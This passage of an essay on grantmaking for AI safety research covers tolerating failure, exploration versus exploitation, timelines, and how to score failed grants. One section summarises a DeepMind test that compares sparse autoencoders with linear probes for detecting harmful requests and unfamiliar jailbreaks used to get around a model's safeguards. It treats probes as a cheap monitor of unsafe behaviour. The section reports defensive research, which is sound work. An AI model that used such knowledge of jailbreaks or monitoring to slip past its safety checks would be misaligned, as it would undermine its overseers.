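| 10% chance of $8 million | $296,000 | −$200,000 |

A funder that could stop funding a project would gain from either one, but a funder that had promised to continue would back the safer project and reject the radical one. Its grantees might then take more risks within their projects, while its overall portfolio became more cautious. Studies of funded projects can miss this shift toward caution. Manso, for instance, cites a 2010 study by Tian and Wang, who found that startups were more innovative if their investors tolerated failure, but that comparison leaves out the startups those investors turned down.

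The promise could still be worthwhile if it made researchers much more likely to succeed. In the radical project, it would have to raise the chance of success from 10% to 12.5% to break even, and to about 16% to do as well as the staged grant. That 62% increase is smaller than the 96% rise in the number of top papers among Hughes scientists, but larger than the 41% rise in the share of their papers that reached the top. Even 41% may overstate the effect of tolerance alone, since Hughes gave its scientists much more than that.

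A funder can avoid much of this conflict by protecting the researcher rather than the project. In Manso's model, the researcher drops the new method after one failure and keeps working. Hughes lets its scientists change direction, and gives them time to find other funding if it ends their appointment. In the example, the funder stops 64 of every 100 radical projects after the pilot. If it paid each of those researchers $50,000 while they looked for new work, the average gain would fall only from $296,000 to $264,000. The lemonade experiment suggests that such payments restore some, but not all, willingness to explore.

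### Who would benefit from more tolerance

Tolerating failure helps most when a researcher has a safe alternative and would suffer badly from a failure. It also helps if the researcher can move quickly to another idea, as Hughes scientists could. Stopping makes more sense when early results are informative, the remaining work is expensive and the team can't easily do anything else. A funder also needs more reason to trust a newcomer than someone like the Hughes scientists, who had shown that they would work hard without close supervision.

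None of these studies covered AI safety researchers as a group, but some of the conditions for tolerance probably apply to them. Many of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants went to individuals, who may have had no permanent job to return to if a project failed. The survey of professors suggests that a slightly longer grant wouldn't make them much bolder, while guaranteed pay for a period after a failure would address their problem more directly. But many of them are early in their careers, so a funder would have less evidence about how they would use the freedom.

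The evidence for tolerance is also about how funders treat the people they already support, so it doesn't show that a funder should never raise its standards for new proposals. A funder that had to tighten its criteria after many grants failed could still honour its promises to existing grantees and tell applicants that an honest failure wouldn't count against them when they next apply.

An AI safety funder could test whether this kind of security changes what people propose. It could invite researchers to apply and promise a randomly chosen half of them three months' pay if it later ended their project. Outside experts who didn't know which applicants had received the promise could grade how bold and how valuable each proposal was. The funder would learn whether the promise had led to better ideas or only to riskier ones, years before it could count the hits.

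## How much to explore when time is limited

A funder can exploit, by putting its money into the research directions that have worked best so far, or explore, by spending some of it to find out whether other directions are better. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) argued that organisations need both. An organisation that only explores pays for many experiments but develops few of them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a mediocre option because it never finds a better one.

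March expected organisations to explore too little. Familiar work brings quicker and more certain results, and practice makes an organisation better at it, so a new activity looks worse even if it would eventually be better. The hot stove effect can also keep a funder away from an area where early grants failed.

Exploration helps only if the funder has time to use what it learns. Some AI safety funders think they may have only a few years before AI systems become so powerful that today's research comes too late. If they are right, they have a reason to explore less.

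### The bandit problem

Mathematicians study this choice as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown payoffs and learns about each one only by playing it. Trying an unfamiliar machine uses a turn the player could have spent on the best machine found so far.

*Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reports that researchers long considered the problem intractable, until Gittins and Jones found a simple solution to one version of it. The player gives each machine a score, now called the Gittins index, and always plays the machine with the highest score. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the score as the guaranteed payoff that would make the player indifferent between taking it and trying the machine.

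One of their examples applies easily to grants. A funder can fully fund only one project. It already knows of one worth 10, and it can test either of two others at a cost of 1 each. Those two are worth nothing if they fail.

| Project | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Average gain if the funder tests only this one | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 14 | 1.0 | 12 |
| B | 20% | 18 | 0.6 | 13 |

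Since the funder can run both tests, it should start with B, the long shot, even though A would be the better choice if it could run only one. Testing B first gives an average result of 11.4, compared with 11.3 for testing A first, because the funder can skip A if B succeeds and still test A if B fails. B's index is 13 because a funder that already had a project worth 13 would have a 20% chance of gaining 5 from testing B, which on average just covers the cost of the test.

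Grantmaking breaks most of the assumptions that make this rule optimal. A funder makes many grants at once instead of playing one machine at a time. Several research projects may depend on the same idea, so their payoffs may not be independent as the machines' are. An unfunded research direction can also become more or less promising as the field changes, whereas a machine stays the same when nobody is playing it. Finally, the player knows the odds, such as B's 20% chance, but a funder can only guess them.

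The classic version of the problem also goes on forever, with future payoffs discounted at a constant rate. If the player has a fixed number of turns, the score has to depend on how many are left. Scully and Terenin say the proof that the rule is optimal is fragile, but they report that comparing an option with a sure thing often works well even where the proof fails. For any new direction, a funder could ask how good a proven alternative would have to be for the funder to choose it instead.

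### When to give up on a direction

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, modelled the choice between a safe option with a known return and a risky one that may be good or bad. In research terms, a good direction produces hits at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, and a bad one never produces any. If the funder starts with a probability *p* that the direction is good, its belief after *t* years without a hit is:

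*p*·e^(−*rt*) / (1 − *p* + *p*·e^(−*rt*))

The term e^(−*rt*) is the chance that a good direction would produce nothing in *t* years. The table starts from *p* = 50% and *r* = 0.3, or about three hits every ten years.

| Years without a hit | Chance that the direction is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 5% |

A single hit would raise the belief that a direction is good to 100%, because in this model only good directions have hits. In real research, bad directions can have hits too. Keller and Rady studied a version in which the hit rate is either high or low in *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*. If a bad direction still produced 0.1 hits a year, five empty years would lower the belief from 50% to 27% instead of 18%.

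Whether to stop depends on what else the funder could do with the money. Let *s* be the yearly return from the safe option and *g* the average yearly return from a good direction, which is the hit rate multiplied by the value of a hit. A funder that considered only immediate returns would stop when its belief fell to *s*/*g*. Keller and colleagues show that a single funder should continue until its belief falls to:

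μ*s* / [(μ + 1)(*g* − *s*) + μ*s*]

Here μ is the funder's yearly discount rate divided by the hit rate. This threshold is always lower than *s*/*g* because, beyond the immediate value of a hit, the funder also learns that it should keep backing the direction in later years. If no hit comes, the funder can go back to the safe option.

If the safe option returns 1 a year and each hit is worth 10, a good direction returns 3 a year. A funder that considered only immediate returns would stop when its belief that the direction is good fell to 33%, after 2.3 years without a hit. Under the full rule, with a discount rate of 10%, it would continue until that belief fell to 11%, after 6.9 years without a hit. For more than four of those years, the direction's expected immediate return is lower than the safe option's, but the chance of learning that the direction is good justifies continuing. A funder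 following the full rule will still abandon one in eight good directions.

Funders that can see each other's results have another reason to stop too soon, since each would rather let the others pay for the experiments. Keller and colleagues found that when all funders follow the same strategy, they give up at the same belief as a funder acting alone, however many there are. In the example, four funders working together should continue until their belief falls to about 4%. In Keller and Rady's version, where one success doesn't settle the question, funders also have some reason to persist, because a success could encourage others to fund experiments too.

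AI safety funders may be less tempted to leave exploration to others than the players in the model, who care only about their own returns. A philanthropist can value a success that someone else funded. But funders keep many of their results private, so one may spend years on a direction that another has already tried and abandoned.

### How the time left changes the answer

The discount rate can also represent the risk of running out of time. If there is a constant risk of about 10% a year that the research will stop being useful, the funder has ten years left on average, and the rule gives the same answer as before. If the end date is fixed instead, the funder should stop sooner, because each year without a hit leaves less time to benefit from one. The table uses the same example and ignores any other reason to discount the future.

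| Time left at the start | Empty years before stopping if the end could come at any time | Empty years before stopping if the date is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| 10 years | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 5 years | 5.4 | 3.5 |

Less time makes a funder give up earlier, but halving the time left doesn't halve the length of a worthwhile trial.

A simpler example shows when a trial is worth starting. Suppose a safe option yields 1 a year, while an untried option has a 10% chance of yielding 5 a year and otherwise yields nothing. A one-year trial reveals which. During that year the untried option yields 0.5 on average, so the funder expects to lose 0.5 compared with the safe option. Afterwards the funder has a 10% chance of gaining an extra 4 a year, which is worth 0.4 a year on average. Recovering the expected loss takes 1.25 years, so the trial is worthwhile only if more than 2.25 years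 remain when it starts.

| Years left, including the trial | Average gain or loss from the trial |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.1 |
| 3 | +0.3 |
| 5 | +1.1 |
| 10 | +3.1 |

If the trial took two years instead of one, the funder would need more than 4.5 years. As the horizon shortens, it therefore rules out slow experiments well before quick ones.

In this example, a funder that doesn't know how much time is left should use the average time, not the most likely one. Suppose it sees a 70% chance of having two years and a 30% chance of having twelve. The average is five years, which gives the trial an average gain of 1.1. The trial will probably lose a little, but the possible loss is small and the possible gain grows with the time available. The trial would still be worth running if all results were worth five times as much in the two-year case. Some people argue that money matters most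 when time is short, because fewer people will have had time to act.

### What AI safety funders and forecasters expect

Coefficient Giving has begun to take short AI timelines more seriously. In his March 2026 letter, Alexander Berger wrote that people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He had kept half-expecting progress to slow, but now considered continued fast progress the default. He also noted that extrapolating recent trends this way can drive financial bubbles.

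Coefficient has assigned a senior staff member, Claire Zabel, to build a team that prepares for short timelines and decides which projects would be useful in that case. For now it is still diversifying and favouring work that seems useful in many possible futures. That fits the calculation above, in which a funder that expects little time still gains by preparing for more.

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive vary widely, partly because they use different definitions. In July 2026, the median dates on Metaculus, a forecasting website, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) used a much more demanding standard, under which AI must outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens before 2100, the median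 expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, in 2047. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The next table applies the one-year trial to each date as if safety research stopped being useful on that day.

| Forecast | Years left from late 2026 | Average gain or loss from the trial |
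|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | just under 2 | about −0.2 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | about 6 | +1.5 |
| AGI, superforecasters | about 21 | +7.5 |
| AGI, experts | about 24 | +8.7 |

Only the earliest date makes the trial a bad idea. But none of these dates is a deadline, because safety research might remain useful after AGI arrives, and the most important decisions might come before then. A median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. A funder needs its own estimate of when a result would come too late to matter, and that date may differ between, say, a proposed law and a method for testing AI models.

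A funder with little time could explore closer to what its researchers already know. *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared strategies in a simulation where language models played the scientists, reviewers and funders. After ten years, 41% of the researchers who moved into distant topics were still active, compared with about 53% of those who explored nearby ones. The nearby explorers were also more likely to produce a highly cited paper. This is weak evidence about real funders, and citations in a simulation may have little to do with hits. But researchers who stay close to their expertise probably need less time to learn whether a new idea works.

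### Growing budgets and cheaper experiments

A growing budget makes exploration more valuable because the funder can use a discovery to direct more money later. If the funder in the example expected its budget to double after the trial year, and a good option could use the extra money equally well, the trial would break even after 1.6 years instead of 2.25. Coefficient's technical AI safety giving more than tripled in 2025, to $157 million.

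The best share of a budget to spend on exploration can change as the budget grows. A funder might pay for one trial in each of several directions, learn what each direction is worth, and put the rest of its budget into the best one. If the directions' values follow the exponential distribution used earlier for projects, the best number of trials depends on how many the whole budget could fund.

| Trials the whole budget could buy | Best number of trials | Share of the budget spent on trials |
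|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 100 | 21 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 151 | 15% |

The funder moves down the table if its budget grows or trials get cheaper. It should then try many more directions but spend a smaller share of its money on them, so a falling share doesn't prove that a funder has become too cautious. With a tail as heavy as the one Othman estimated for startups, the best share would be about 43% for any large budget. If no single direction could use all the remaining money well, the funder would need several good ones, which is a reason to explore more.

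Coefficient's experience shows that easier research can also favour exploitation. Berger explained that by early 2025, better AI had made empirical safety research more tractable, and the field mainly lacked funding and talent, no longer useful research approaches. Coefficient responded with a call for proposals in several priority directions. If a field already has good directions but too little money to pursue them, another dollar may achieve more when spent on those directions than on a search for new ones. The published totals don't show how much of the $157 million went to exploration.

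AI agents, which can write code and run experiments with little supervision, could shorten the trials. If they let a team finish the one-year trial in three months, it would be worth running with only about seven months left. If they doubled the rate at which a good direction produced hits, a funder would learn as much from two and a half years without a hit as it now does from five. Faster AI progress could therefore reduce the time left but let funders fit more tests into it.

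This works only if the agents speed up the trial. If they doubled every direction's yearly output without shortening the trial, the funder would lose twice as much output during the trial and gain twice the benefit, so it would still need 2.25 years. Agents may help a laboratory test a method for monitoring AI models faster, but a funder still has to wait to see how a training programme's participants do in their careers, or how governments respond to a policy proposal. Funders also need staff to find projects and judge the results. Coefficient's grantmakers are already short of time, so cheaper experiments could leave it with more results than it can assess.

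### When to retry an old failure

Mathematicians call options that change while nobody is using them "restless" bandits. According to Niño-Mora, finding the best policy for these is computationally intractable in general, but Peter Whittle proposed a useful approximation. It scores each project by how much someone would have to pay the funder to leave it unfunded for now. The score can rise while the project is unfunded, so a project the funder once dropped can return to the top of the list.

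In the earlier example, the funder abandoned a direction when it had an 11% chance of being good. If each year brings a 5% chance that new tools or discoveries will turn a bad direction into a good one, and good ones stay good, that chance rises to 31% after five years. The funder would then have reason to run another small trial, even though it has seen no new results from the direction itself.

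March's simulations suggest that organisations can easily miss such changes. He modelled an organisation of 50 people that kept a shared set of beliefs about 30 facts. The people learned from the shared beliefs, which adjusted to match those of the best-informed people. In one version, each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in every period. The organisation's knowledge improved at first, but as everyone came to agree, the organisation stopped adapting and its beliefs eventually became no more accurate than chance.

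Replacing 10% of the people in each period prevented this decline. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some disagreed with the shared beliefs in useful ways. March warned that the benefit would shrink if the organisation recruited people who already agreed with it. Coefficient planned to hire about 70 people in 2026, and some of them may question its past conclusions if it doesn't choose them solely because they agree with its current strategy.

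Change is also a reason to explore carefully, because a good new direction may not stay good for long. In the one-year trial, the new direction has to remain useful for at least 1.25 years afterwards for the trial to be worthwhile. A funder should therefore retry an old failure only when it can name something that has changed since. A project that failed because the AI models of its day couldn't do the task is a strong candidate, particularly if an agent can now repeat the experiment in a few weeks. A project whose central argument was wrong would need a new one first.

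## What a failed grant is worth

To decide sensibly whether to retry a failed project, a funder must know why it failed. That knowledge may be worth more than the grant cost. But almost anyone can claim to have learned something from a failure, so funders need to check such claims.

The funder should judge the decision, the outcome and the lesson separately, because a project can fail even though the funder was right to back it, and people can still learn something useful from a badly chosen one.

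### Outcome bias

People tend to think worse of a decision when it turns out badly, even if they know everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students 15 medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose heart surgery for a man with chest pain. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

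Across seven such pairs, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect the ratings. Seven said no, even though they had rated the successes higher.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 692 people and showed the successes and failures to different groups. The ratings differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a larger effect than in the original. Among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was still 0.64.

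In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, people rated choices between gambles and safer options. They thought worse of a choice when they learned that the rejected option would have paid more. A funder that looks up its rejected applicants could make the same mistake if it finds that one of them succeeded, since that success doesn't prove the rejection was unreasonable.

Outcomes can still be evidence about a decision. If a reviewer doesn't know what the funder knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect that the funder ignored a warning. A series of results can also show that the funder's probability estimates were wrong.

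To reduce the bias, a funder could ask outsiders to rate the original case for each grant before they learn what happened. The set should include successful grants too, or the outsiders will guess that every grant failed. This won't work for famous grants, whose results the outsiders already know.

### When a failure changes a decision

Suppose a research agenda has a 20% chance of working. A $5 million programme based on it would return $30 million if the agenda works and nothing otherwise, so the average net gain is $1 million. The funder first pays $200,000 for a pilot, which succeeds 80% of the time if the agenda works and 5% of the time if it doesn't.

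| Pilot result | How often this happens | Chance that the agenda works | Average gain or loss from the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | – | 20% | +$1 million |
| Success | 20% | 80% | +$19 million |
| Failure | 80% | 5% | −$3.5 million |

If the pilot fails, the funder can cancel the programme and avoid an expected loss of $3.5 million. Since the pilot has an 80% chance of failing, it is worth $2.8 million on average, 14 times its cost. All of that value comes from the failures, because after a success the funder does what it would have done anyway.

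A funder learns nothing of value from a failed pilot if it would run the programme whatever the pilot found. It might run the programme anyway because it has already promised the money or because its staff won't accept a bad result. The failure might still help someone else.

A failure can also be too weak as evidence to justify a change. Suppose the pilot fails 50% of the time when the agenda works and 60% of the time when it doesn't. A failure only lowers the chance that the agenda works from 20% to about 17%. The programme still gains a little on average, so the funder should continue.

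How much a failed pilot saves also depends on the starting odds. If the agenda had only a 10% chance of working, the programme would lose $2 million on average, so the funder wouldn't run it without a successful pilot. A failed pilot would then save no money, even if the original, more accurate pilot had been well worth trying because it might have succeeded.

### Learning from other people's failures

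A failure can be worth more if other people hear about it. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied how drug companies reacted when a competitor dropped a project. He looked at drugs in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works.

| Competitor's failed project | Effect on how often companies dropped their own |
|---|---|
| Same disease market and same technology | More than doubled |
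| Different market, same technology | Rose 18% |
| Same market, different technology | No change on average |

Krieger estimated that without this learning, companies would have kept trials running for another 1,683 project-quarters, or 3.7% longer in total. He estimated that they moved more than $2 billion elsewhere. Some of the abandoned drugs might have worked, so these estimates don't show that companies were always right to stop.

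Research funders probably learn less from one another than drug developers do. Krieger chose to study the drug industry partly because news of failures becomes public quickly there, while a failed grant may appear only in a private report. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* concludes that even biotech firms pay too little attention to less noticeable failures, and suggests that studying the cheaper ones could help prevent expensive ones. Many failed speculative grants are also small enough to go unnoticed.

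### Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary. They hoped each entry would match a recognisable concept, which would make it easier to see what the model was doing.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether these dictionaries helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. Some of the requests used unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers compared the dictionaries with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's numbers.

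The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used a single dictionary entry couldn't even fit the training examples. One that used about 20 entries did well on familiar types of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team deprioritised basic research on sparse autoencoders and turned to other ways of studying models. It also suggested that companies could use linear probes to monitor models for unsafe behaviour with little compute. This was an informative failure by the standard of the pilot example, because it helped change what the researchers did next.

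But the team wouldn't have changed direction because of this test alone. Other researchers were also reporting disappointing results. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match several apparent advantages of sparse autoencoders. Two of its five authors also worked on the DeepMind test, so the results weren't fully independent. Without DeepMind's test, the field would probably have learned much the same thing a little later.

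In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the method recovered only 9% of them. These results don't prove that better versions will fail. The DeepMind team still found the method useful for spotting problems in its data, and said that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

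This was a company's own research, not a grant, but a funder can learn from how the team shared it. The researchers didn't think the work suited a formal paper, so they published informal notes. A funder could pay grantees for a few extra days to write similar notes when a project fails.

### A startup's postmortem

Coordinal Research tried to build a platform where AI agents would do AI safety research. It raised $125,000 in 2025, as an investment rather than a grant, and wound down in 2026. Its founder published a detailed postmortem.

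The founder had split with two cofounders, spent months applying for grants and tried to do several jobs at once. A friend who finally tested the app couldn't work out how to use it. The founder did roughly triple the system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in about a month with $30,000 of computing power. But newer AI models soon matched or beat those results, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had already replaced some of the startup's early software.

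This failure is weak evidence about whether AI can automate safety research, because the project had so many other problems. It is better evidence of the risk of building general tools that AI companies are likely to build themselves. If another group proposed a similar platform, a funder could ask what it would offer that the companies probably won't have released by the time it is built. The postmortem would be valuable if the answer led the funder to reject or redesign the project.

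Founders can misjudge why their projects failed. A funder should give one founder's explanation more weight if other failed projects had the same problem.

The founder also suspected that a small grant can do more harm than good if it keeps a project going without paying for enough work to finish it. Without the $125,000, the founder might have stopped sooner and found other work, or carried on with even less money. Funders can reduce this risk by making the first grant large enough to pay for a complete test, even a small one.

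### What grantees do afterwards

A failed project can also help its researchers do better work later, as Neuronpedia's abandoned game may have done. Manifund gave Joseph Bloom $25,000 for six months of independent research in the same month that it funded Neuronpedia. He released software for studying sparse autoencoders and worked with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, the collection of autoencoders that DeepMind's researchers later used in their test. Even if sparse autoencoders never become very useful, his grant may have helped people find that out. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

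It is hard to know how much of this the grants caused. Bloom had already been working independently for six months, so he might have found another way to continue. Rob Long's Eleos AI later carried out a welfare evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the first that an AI company had officially commissioned. Without Manifund's grant, Long might have taken a job instead of starting Eleos, or he might have started it anyway.

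If a funder credits each failed grant with everything its recipient later achieves, hardly any grant will count as a failure. The funder would get a fairer idea of what its grants added by comparing all its grantees with applicants who narrowly missed funding.

### What failures cost

A failed grant can use up work worth much more than the funder paid. Coordinal's founder worked without a salary and estimated that the same work would have cost almost $1 million a year at industry rates. If the founder would otherwise have done useful safety research, the field also lost that research.

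The money could also have paid for another project. Suppose the funder in the pilot example could get $3 of value from each dollar it spent elsewhere. The $200,000 pilot then costs $600,000 in forgone value, and the $5 million programme costs $15 million. Since the programme returns only $6 million on average without a pilot, the funder wouldn't have run it, so a failed pilot no longer saves anything. The pilot is still worth running, but only because it might succeed.

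Some grants also do harm. Coefficient Giving's example is a badly run advocacy campaign that sets back the policy it was meant to promote. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 10% chance of doing $20 million of good and a 5% chance of doing $30 million of damage. On average, the grant produces a net loss of $500,000, but a funder who ignored the damage would expect a net gain of $1 million.

### The dispute over OpenAI

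The AI safety grant that people most often call harmful went to OpenAI. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It thought that if very powerful AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised the funder, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

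Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, but OpenAI didn't remain a conventional non-profit. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and became a public benefit corporation in 2025, with the non-profit keeping a 26% stake. In 2023 the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he soon returned.

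Critics argue that the grant helped OpenAI develop AI faster, leaving less time to make it safe. They also say that it made OpenAI look more responsible and encouraged people who cared about safety to work there. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argues that OpenAI may have diverted money and attention from groups working directly on the dangers of superintelligence. To these critics, Altman's return shows that the influence Open Philanthropy hoped to gain was worth little.

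Defenders reply that OpenAI would have existed without the grant. One of them, who had reviewed messages from the time, thought OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company sooner, so the grant might have slowed it down slightly. Defenders also point out that when the board removed Altman, many observers thought he might not return. If he hadn't, the same critics might have considered the board seat a success.

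That last point is a fair warning about outcome bias, but it doesn't settle whether the grant did harm. OpenAI's expenses in 2017 were around $32 million, so $10 million a year could have paid for a lot of work. The grant may have had little effect on the speed of AI development if other donors would have replaced the money, and a much larger effect if they wouldn't have. Nobody outside OpenAI and its funders can easily tell whether other donors would have replaced it.

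Open Philanthropy's original decision also deserves criticism even without hindsight. The published case gave no estimate of how much the money might speed up AI development, and treated general support for OpenAI as probably beneficial. The personal connections were another reason to have someone independent assess the grant. The funder's main donors do not appear to have profited from the grant, since Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that neither they nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

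Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review after three years, but people who later looked for a published version couldn't find one. In 2026 a reader replying to a Coefficient Giving recruitment post asked for public reflection on what went wrong. According to a second-hand account, a staff member said the partnership had led to good changes that she couldn't disclose. An independent reviewer with access to confidential records could check that claim and publish a conclusion without revealing the details.

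### A scoring scheme

A funder could classify each failed grant by working down the following table and stopping at the first description that fits. Someone who neither made nor received the grant should do this.

| Category | Evidence required | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful grant | The project probably left things worse than they would have been without the grant | Count the damage and look for warnings the funder missed |
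| Delayed result | A specific result could still arrive by a specific date | Review it once more on that date |
| Informative failure | Someone made a different decision because of what the project found | Credit the grant with the value of that change |
| Uninformative failure | None of the above | Count the full cost |

The funder should assess harm first, so that a useful lesson can't cancel it. If informed people still disagree about whether a grant did harm, as they do about the grant to OpenAI, the funder should record the dispute and give a range of estimates. It should also list separately the grants it knows too little about to judge, like the six in the Long-Term Future Fund review, instead of assuming that their results are late.

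A delayed result should get only one extension, or a grantee could postpone failure forever. To judge whether a failure was informative, the scorer should ask the person whose decision it changed, since the grantee has a reason to exaggerate. If that person can't say what they would otherwise have done, the scorer should count the failure as uninformative for now.

The credit for an informative failure should also depend on what would have happened without it. Suppose the $5 million programme had a 60% chance of going ahead, and there was a 50% chance that nobody else would have found the problem in time. The credit for the pilot is then 60% × 50% × $3.5 million, or $1.05 million. If the programme had only a 10% chance of going ahead, the credit falls to $175,000, which is less than the pilot cost.

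The funder should grade its original decision separately, based on what it knew at the time, because whether a failure is informative can depend on luck. It should count an informative failure as a hit only if the failure meets the standard for a hit that the funder set in advance.
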